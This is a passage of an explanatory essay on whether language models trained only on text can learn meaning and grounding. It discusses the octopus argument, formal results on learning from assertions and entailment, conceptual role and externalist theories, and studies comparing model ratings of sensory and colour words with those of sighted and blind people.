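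The octopus may get away with small talk. But then the islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how well it works, and later she asks how to fight off a bear with a few sticks. The octopus knows which words tend to occur near "coconut" and "rope", but it has no idea what coconuts and ropes are. Bender and Koller thought it would fail at this point. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

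1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to convey and usually concern things outside language.
2. A language model's training text contains only form, such as the characters in a file.
3. A learner that receives only one side of a relation can't learn the relation.
4. So a system trained only on form can't learn meaning.

We can picture the relation as a table with one column for expressions and one for intents. Understanding an utterance means finding the right intent for it, but a corpus contains only the column of expressions.

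This claim is about learning and implies nothing about consciousness. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn meaning from data that pair text with something else, so their argument doesn't directly apply to systems that also train on images or human ratings. It does apply to base models trained only on text.

The prediction that the octopus would give itself away has not held up. In an appendix, Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the question about the bear and got useless replies, but current models give sensible advice about both bears and catapults. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, therefore change the story so that the islanders may never notice the switch. Without a failure as evidence, only the intuition that the messages mean nothing to the octopus remains, and the argument depends much more on its third premise.

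That premise is plausible if learning meaning requires the text to fix what each word refers to, since Putnam's swap of the cat and the dog leaves every true sentence true. It is false if it implies that text carries no information about the second column. The counts for "ski" and "December", for instance, reflect what people do, so the missing column influenced which entries appear in the first.

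### What a learner can get from assertions

*Climbing towards NLU* also discusses a system that tries to learn a programming language from source code alone, without running any programs. That code may include tests, for example a line that sets x to 3 followed by a line that asserts that x equals 3. Programmers normally write assertions that hold, so these tests are evidence about what the code does. Similarly, people usually try to write true sentences, so "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" is evidence that the two descriptions fit one animal.

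Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much a perfect learner could get from assertions. They gave it more help than any corpus would. For any two expressions, it may ask whether they have the same value in a given context, where a context κ is the text before and after an expression. It must turn each expression e into a representation μ(e) after a finite number of questions. A second program δ, which can't ask any questions, then has to tell from two representations whether the expressions have the same value:

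δ(μ(e), μ(e′), κ) = 1 exactly when V(e, κ) = V(e′, κ)

Here V(e, κ) is the value of e in context κ. If this works for every language in a class, the learner can emulate the semantics of that class.

The first theorem is that emulation is possible for strongly transparent languages, in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. In simple arithmetic, for example, "2+6" is always 8. The learner goes through all possible strings, starting with the shortest, and checks whether each has the same value as the target expression. It stops at the first match, which is "8" for both "2+6" and "4+4". It represents the target expression by the position of that match in the list, so expressions with equal values get the same number.

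The learner sorts expressions into groups with equal values without ever learning what 8 is. It would sort them equally well if the numerals stood for lengths of rope. Emulation in this sense is knowledge of structure, and it doesn't connect any expression with a thing in the world.

For the second theorem, Merrill and colleagues constructed languages in which even this is impossible. Each program checks whether a number n is less than M and prints the result. The learner can see n but not M, which is fixed for the whole language and may be infinite. The learner has to represent the check in a way that reveals whether its value is "True" for any given n. Suppose it tests many values of n up to a million, and the result is always "True". M could be infinite, or it could be 1,000,001. The learner would produce the same representation in both cases, because the results so far are the same, but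 the correct results differ for every larger n. However many values the learner tests before it stops, its representation will be wrong for some value of M.

This limit on learning from text applies to a strict standard of success, which allows no error in any of infinitely many contexts. Merrill and colleagues note that if n can't exceed some maximum, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range. With a maximum of a million, that takes about 20 questions. Someone who could run the programs, but not look up M, would be no better off, because after a million runs M could still be either infinite or very large. The theorem therefore seems to show a limit of finite evidence more than a special defect of text.

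Merrill and colleagues don't prove anything about English, but they expect it to be harder than code, partly because the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on surroundings the text doesn't mention. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) supports the emphasis on transparency with an experiment on networks trained only on the expressions of a small logical language. The networks could consistently evaluate and compare these expressions when the language was strongly transparent, and did substantially worse when it wasn't.

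Bender and Koller can say that tests contain more than form, because they record what the code does. But by that standard, ordinary text also contains more than form whenever people write something because it is true. If such text counts as more than form, the second premise is false of real corpora. If it counts as form, the third premise is too strong, because a learner can get at least part of a language's semantics from it.

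### Meaning as conceptual role

The first premise has critics as well. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that a word's meaning depends on what it refers to. "Perpetual motion machine" refers to nothing, but we know what it means. "Postage stamp" does refer to things, but stamps could also be made of glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. Nobody has considered all these cases in advance, so we can't have learned the word as a list of things it refers to. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that we learned a stamp's role, as something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it.

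According to conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. The symbol AND means "and" because it gives the right results when combined with TRUE and FALSE. In physics, f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them exactly. Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn such relations from text because human concepts shaped the text, just as one can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them.

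They answer the point about communicative intent separately. They say a model has intent in one sense if its sentences express internal states with the right conceptual roles, and in another if it plans what a sentence will achieve. They think large models probably do this planning implicitly. The first sense is rather thin, since people normally intend to convey something *to someone*. The second is closer to what Bender and Koller had in mind.

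Harnad could accept most of the examples. He allows words to be grounded indirectly, as when we understand "perpetual motion machine" because we understand "motion" and "machine". His dictionary is a problem because none of its words are grounded. Piantadosi and Hill also leave room for reference, which they treat as one optional part of a concept's role. On their view, the octopus knows part of what "coconut" means but is missing other parts, such as what coconuts look like. Meaning then comes in degrees, and the conclusion that a text-trained system has none looks wrong.

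Bender has continued to argue that meaning cannot be learned from text alone. In a 2023 essay, she asked readers to imagine being in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited Thai books, but no pictures and no help from any other language, and asked how they would learn what anything meant. Someone might recognise a translation of a familiar story, but that would bring in knowledge from outside the library.

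The example shows how hard the task is, but also how poor our intuitions about it are. Piantadosi and Hill mention programs that translate between two languages without a dictionary, roughly as vec2vec translates between two models. An English speaker with enough computing power could therefore learn a good deal of Thai from those books. But this works because the English words already mean something to her. That is why Harnad's dictionary example is about learning a *first* language, and the octopus has no first language to match with English.

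### Text with a history

The second premise, that training text is only form, has attracted two different objections. Structuralists such as Gastaldi reject the separation of form and meaning because they think each divides up the other. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the order of words often mirrors the order of things. In "Veni, vidi, vici", for example, the verbs follow the order in which Caesar came, saw and conquered. They even think it plausible that models have learned something like Wolfram's semantic laws, which would reflect the world as well as language.

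Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, appeal to the history of words. Suppose some ants happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and a student called Luke texts you the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved that result. This is so even if Luke has never read anything else about Peano, and everything substantial he believes about him is true of Gödel instead.

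Luke's word "Peano" still refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this externalist view of reference in the 1970s. On this view, what a speaker knows or has experienced doesn't determine what her words refer to. In Putnam's example, a speaker who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech.

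A model trained on the sentence that Luke read also gets the name "Peano" from human writers. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the question is whether the model belongs to the community whose use of the name goes back to Peano, and they leave it open. Perhaps a speaker must at least intend, without thinking about it, to use a word as others do, and it is hard to say whether a model has that intention. But they warn against demanding more of models than of young children. They also imagine a man, Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber and learned English from a text screen connected to his brain. Most people would presumably say that Izzy can refer to Peano.

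If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the causal answer to Putnam's cats and dogs favours people over models less than it first appears, because a causal chain can reach a model through other people's words. This is compatible with the octopus argument. They note that Bender and Koller's main claim is that a system can't *learn* how words relate to things, whereas their own question is whether the system's words relate to things at all. Luke, for example, refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, so this kind of reference is a poor measure of understanding.

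Harnad draws the opposite conclusion from the same dependence on people. In the blog post *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), he says that language models pass the written version of Turing's test by "cheating", with a superhuman database of texts from people whose words are grounded. A model, like a dictionary, can explain zebras to someone who knows horses and stripes, yet remain ungrounded itself. Both sides agree that the model is linked to the world through people, but they disagree about whether that link is enough for the model itself to mean something by its words.

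### Vectors with a function

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the vectors inside a model could be about things in the world, regardless of how people interpret them. They call this the vector grounding problem, and their proposed solution draws on the theories of biological function that other philosophers have used to answer Fodor's disjunction problem.

On these theories, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, perhaps indirectly, and has the function of doing so because a process of selection favoured it for carrying that information. Similarly, hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it.

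Text meets the first condition, because people's interactions with the world shape what they write. For the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on preference alignment. If human judges prefer answers with fewer false statements, training strengthens the internal states that led to true answers. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so these states acquire the function of tracking facts, even if the model often gets the facts wrong.

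Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough for meaning. Othello-GPT is a small network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its vectors that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed the vectors to switch a square from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Tracking the board helped the network predict moves, so training selected for internal states that did this. But Othello has exact rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen in ordinary text only in limited areas.

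The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that base models are already impressive, so a fairly marginal stage of training can't be what makes a system's states be about something. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is doesn't determine whether its states are about anything. Some very simple animals have internal states that represent things, and a complicated system might have none.

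Cojocariu (2026) raises a more serious objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* The theory works well for a frog, which goes hungry if its fly detector misfires. But human judges decide whether a language model's answers succeed, so the model's connection with the world derives from theirs. One could add that judges who share a false belief will reward answers that express it. The selected states might therefore have the function of tracking what judges believe, and defenders of the theory need a reason to say that the states track the facts instead.

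This objection has less force for robots. In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and movements together. Training preserves some of these systems' internal states because they help the robot choose actions that work, which is closer to the frog's situation. But merely attaching a finished language model to a robot to pass on commands doesn't give the model's vectors any new function.

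Cojocariu concludes that no test conducted in language could distinguish grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of language. If so, a model's success with words is no evidence that its words are grounded, and its failures are weak evidence that they aren't. Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim is also limited, since they say explicitly that a system can have states with content without understanding language or being conscious.

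### Structure and meaning apart

A program can capture mathematical structure where there is nothing to understand. The two rules for balanced parentheses fit in a few lines of code that can correctly classify any string as balanced or unbalanced. These rules define the language exactly, but its strings have no meaning.

Messages can also have meaning without such structure. Suppose two spies have a codebook that assigns a message to each of 1,000 numbers, so that 417 means "burn the letters" and 418 means "the ferry is late". They send every number equally often and in no particular order. The spies understand each other, but a model trained on their traffic would learn only which numbers occur, because the traffic contains no patterns.

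Participants in the debate also combine the two claims in different ways. Harnad, one of the firmest critics of machine understanding, denies that ChatGPT understands anything, but he suspects that it does so well because language has regularities that appear only in enormous amounts of text. He guesses, for example, that the overall pattern of what people say and don't say resembles the world, even though single words don't resemble the things they refer to. By contrast, *Understanding AI* (2024) applies philosophical theories of meaning to language models and concludes that they already understand language in an elementary sense.

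Inferring understanding from structure requires a theory like this to connect them. Conceptual role theory does so most directly, because it makes the right network of relations sufficient for much of meaning. Even this theory requires particular relations, which parentheses lack. None of the arguments above supports the opposite inference, from a lack of understanding in the models to a lack of structure in language. Searle's argument, for example, is compatible with rules for Chinese that are entirely mathematical.

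The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick proposes that researchers settle the question of grounding by studying the models' internals instead of relying on thought experiments. This is the right approach for a conceptual role theorist, but for Coelho Mollo and Millière it isn't enough. They consider an untrained network whose random starting numbers happen to match those of a trained one exactly. The two networks would give the same answers and contain the same vectors in the same arrangement. On their account, only the trained network's vectors would be about anything, because only that network has a history that gave its vectors a function.

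## Grounding: what text alone reveals of meaning and the perceived world

Harnad and other critics hold that text leaves out what people learn through their senses. Researchers can test part of this claim without first agreeing on a theory of meaning. If the critics are right, a model trained only on text should be worse at predicting how much people experience flowers by smell than at predicting whether people like them. The test needs a record of what people know about words and a model trained without images, sounds or movements, which is harder to find than the record.

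### Rating 4,442 words

Psychologists have asked people to rate words. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated 5,553 English words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses (including sensations inside the body) and through actions of each of five parts of the body.

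Xu, Peng and colleagues asked four models these questions in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025). They asked about seven of the Glasgow qualities for all 5,553 words, and about the senses and actions for the 4,442 words that appear in both collections. They classified GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM as text-only models, and GPT-4 and Gemini as models that also learned from images.

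GPT-3.5's ratings of how good or bad things are had a correlation of 0.90 with people's average ratings. But people disagree with each other too, so Xu and colleagues also compared each model's agreement with individual people to the agreement between one person and another. We can call it a match if they found no evidence that the model agreed less well:

| Type of quality | Number of qualities | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | GPT-4 | Gemini |
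|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Sensory | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Motor | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The two text-only models had no sensory or motor matches, as the critics would predict, but this doesn't rule out some knowledge of the senses and actions. GPT-3.5, for instance, came fairly close to people on actions of the head, though PaLM's agreement with individuals on motor qualities was mostly near zero.

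To estimate the effect of images, Xu and colleagues calculated how strongly each quality correlates with vision in people's ratings. The correlation is 0.69 for how easy something is to imagine and 0.01 for taste. GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5 more for qualities with a stronger correlation, which accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement across the 18 qualities. For Gemini and PaLM, it accounted for 26%.

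Images may well have helped, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of images. They also mention that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so images can't be the only way to reach that level. It also isn't clear what GPT-4 was trained on. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) describe the version they tested in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* as trained exclusively on text.

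Poor ratings also don't prove that the information is missing from text. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) argues, in reply to Xu and colleagues, that weak sensory representations don't rule out better ones. But good ratings may make a model look more human than it is. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of concepts instead of rating them. It found a large and consistent gap between people and the 21 models it tested, even for abstract concepts, so the gap isn't limited to words for things we can see or touch.

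### Colour words

Colour is a sharper test, because only sight reveals it and scientists have a good map of how it looks to people. This map, CIELAB, gives every colour three coordinates: lightness, position between red and green, and position between blue and yellow. The distance between two points corresponds roughly to how different the colours look.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used the names that 51 Americans gave to 330 colour samples. They calculated an average position in the CIELAB colour space for each of the 18 most common names. They then checked whether language models' vectors for each name ranked the other colours by similarity in the same order as these positions did, for example whether "red" was closer to "orange" than to "green".

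Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of such comparisons on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. The best layer of BERT, an early Google language model, scored 0.24 on colour words in simple sentences, meaning the rankings agreed on about 62% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Fixed word vectors scored 0.23. A plain table of pointwise mutual information, the measure of association behind word2vec, scored 0.17. The signal was real but modest, and counts of neighbouring words already contained most of it, as with the months and the maps of places.

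In a second test, a linear probe predicted the samples' CIELAB coordinates with a selectivity of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 for both the language models and word counts. Random vectors might have done nearly as well, because Abdou and colleagues represented each sample by an average of the vectors for its names, weighted by how many people had chosen each name. Samples that look alike tend to get the same names, so their averages would be similar whatever vectors the names had.

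Newer and much larger models show a similar pattern. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) compared CIELAB with vectors for colour descriptions at every layer of six models, five of them text-only. They measured the match with centred kernel alignment, which is 1 for a perfect match and was near zero when they shuffled the colours. In samples of 122 English descriptions, the text-only models scored 0.20 to 0.26 in their best layers but only 0.08 to 0.17 in their last. Three of the five scored highest before the first round of attention, when each token still has its fixed vector.

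Wording made a large difference. Descriptions with a basic colour term, such as "bright red", reached 0.31 to 0.41, while others, such as "dull teal" or "shark skin", reached only 0.07 to 0.10. A probe separated warm colours from cool ones with up to 96.7% accuracy, but it could do this by sorting the common colour words into two groups, without a detailed map of how colours look.

Loyola and colleagues also found that the models arranged colours similarly across languages, especially in the early layers. They conclude that "universal does not mean grounded", arguing that the shared arrangement reflects how languages name colours and not how colours look. The two explanations are hard to separate, since people with much the same eyes invented the names. The weaker match in the last layers is also poor evidence that text lacks information about colour, because those layers prepare a prediction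 of the next word and need not keep information that the prediction doesn't use.

### What people born blind know

In the seventeenth century, the philosopher John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He thought a blind person who had heard that marigolds are yellow might repeat it while believing that "yellow" named a texture.

People born blind know a good deal about colour. They know that orange is more like red than like blue, and *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) reports that many of them associate red with "hot" and blue with "cold", much as sighted people do. But blind people also have touch, hearing and conversation, so what they learn without sight may be more than text alone could teach.

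In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to sort cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is, rather than mainly remembering what others have told them. If they had relied mainly on memory, they should have known colour best, because sighted participants described it most consistently. Someone who knows that robins are birds can infer that they have wings and feathers, but this method fails for colour, since polar bears, sheep and swans are all white. It also led to some mistakes about texture, as only the sighted participants grouped hippos, rhinos, elephants and pigs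 separately from other land mammals.

Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, replied that sighted people's language is no help in learning the typical colours of animals. That is plausible, because people seldom say that an elephant is grey. But people who know an object's colour don't necessarily use it to classify the object. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to group them.

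Hauptman and colleagues asked blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 to guess how many colours each of 60 objects has. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as fruit sweets and painkillers, or a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. Only the first object in each pair has a reason to be colourful, and both groups of people and GPT-4 guessed more colours for such objects. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children, and that colours attract a child's attention.

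Individual sighted people's answers had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of a larger sighted group, compared with 0.59 for individual blind people. GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.50 on average with those of individuals in either group. But when Hauptman and colleagues looked at the difference within each pair, GPT-4 resembled the blind participants (0.60) more than the sighted ones (0.23, which could be chance with only 30 pairs). We would expect this if GPT-4 and the blind participants relied on language, while the sighted participants could remember real objects. We don't know whether GPT-4 reasons from an object's purpose, as the blind participants seem to, or draws on descriptions of similar objects.

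### Entailment from sentence probabilities

Colour is a hard case for text. Logic should be easier, because it concerns relations between sentences. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", but not the other way round.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that sentence probabilities would reveal entailment if people always avoided redundancy. They took this assumption from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers are informative but brief. In their model, a speaker who has just said x goes on to say y with a probability proportional to

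exp(α I(y | x; w) − c(y))

where w is what the speaker believes about the world, I is the information that y adds for a listener who has heard x, c is the cost of saying y (its length, for example), and α is the weight the speaker gives to information. If x entails y, then y adds nothing, and the speaker has no more reason to say it than to repeat a sentence. The proof turns this into a test. The sentence x entails y exactly when

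p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end)

Here p(x, y) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y, and p(x, end) is the probability that it consists of x alone. Each side compares saying y next with stopping. Suppose a corpus contains these numbers of texts:

| First sentence | Text ends | Next is "I have a cat" | Next is "I have two cats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have two cats" | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
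| "I have a cat" | 4,000 | 200 | 1,200 |

To test whether "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", we compare 50/1,000 with 200/4,000. Both equal 0.05, so the entailment holds. To test the reverse, we compare 1,200/4,000, which is 0.3, with 50/1,000, which is 0.05. These differ, so "I have a cat" doesn't entail "I have two cats", which would give the listener new information. Dividing the first fraction by the second and taking the logarithm gives a score of 0 for the first test and log 6, or about 1.79, for the reverse.

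The authors later corrected the theorem, because a sentence that nearly contradicts x can also score 0. They also estimate that reliable counts for ten-word sentences would require about 10¹⁷ sentences, or ten million times the training text of GPT-3. A language model can estimate the probabilities of sentences it has never seen, but people hardly ever write the same sentence twice in a row, so training does little to make its estimate of p(y, y) accurate.

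*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, with standard collections of sentence pairs. The scores distinguished entailment from non-entailment well above chance, and on the general collections they did this better for models that predicted text better. But the relation was reversed, because pairs with entailment tended to score higher than the others when they should have scored near zero. The predicted direction mostly held only for sentences with "and" or "or" and for sentences about numbers, like those about the cats.

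The likely reason is that people are more redundant than the theory assumes. Merrill and colleagues searched real text for sentences already entailed by the five sentences before them. These made up 0.24% of the sentences checked from Wikipedia and 1.88% of those from one news collection. On a cautious estimate, speakers who avoided redundancy would produce at most about one such sentence in 22,000. About 44% of the examples were repetitions, and 36% were summaries or conclusions. One restaurant review complains several times about the taste and texture of the oysters, then ends with "Fairly disappointed in the oysters."

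The result was also reversed in a version of the test that allows for people repeating themselves in case the listener missed something. Merrill and colleagues therefore prefer to attribute the reversal to how people explain things. Details make a conclusion easier to take in, which reduces the effort of stating it. Suppose that, compared with stopping, a writer is ten times as likely to add the conclusion after the details as to repeat it after stating it once. The score is then log 10, or about 2.3, which is higher than the 1.79 in the cats example, where there was no entailment.

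This account doesn't yet predict which sentences will follow the original rule. The models' errors might contribute to the reversal, as might shared vocabulary, since an entailed sentence often reuses words from the one before. Still, the reversal is a problem for the theory of speakers more than for the idea that text contains traces of entailment. When Merrill and colleagues fitted the weights of the four probabilities to labelled examples, the weights generally had the reversed signs too.

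### Reference and experience

A program could use this test to sort sentences about cats without any connection to a cat, and so could the octopus on the cable. The colour studies have a similar limitation, because the researchers supplied the link between words and colours. They knew which point in CIELAB belongs to "red", and measured whether the word vectors were arranged in the same way as the points.

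Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the model's words refer to colours. The irregular pattern of the colour words might single out the right pairing of words and colours, as with vec2vec's clouds of vectors, but somebody would still need the colours themselves to make the match.

A spreadsheet of CIELAB coordinates contains all the relations between colours exactly, but nobody thinks the spreadsheet refers to red or sees it. A blind participant who puts the hippo in the wrong colour pile has made a mistake about the colour of hippos, which he could hardly do unless his colour words referred to colours. On the externalist view of reference, even Locke's imaginary blind man has a false belief about yellow rather than a true one about a texture. So a speaker can refer to colours while knowing few of the relations between them. Whether a model can refer to colours depends on its history,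 its links to human speakers or the functions of its internal states, and similarity scores don't measure any of these.

We can learn even less about experience from the scores. People born blind know that red resembles orange without having seen either. When Hauptman and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the colours of instruction manuals, it began its explanation with "Most I've seen", a phrase that is common in human writing and isn't evidence that it had seen any. The models Xu and colleagues tested kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much *human beings* experience each thing through the senses. The ratings therefore measure what a model can report about people's experience, whether or not it has any of its own. A low score wouldn't rule out experience either, since pigeons see colours very well but can't rate words.
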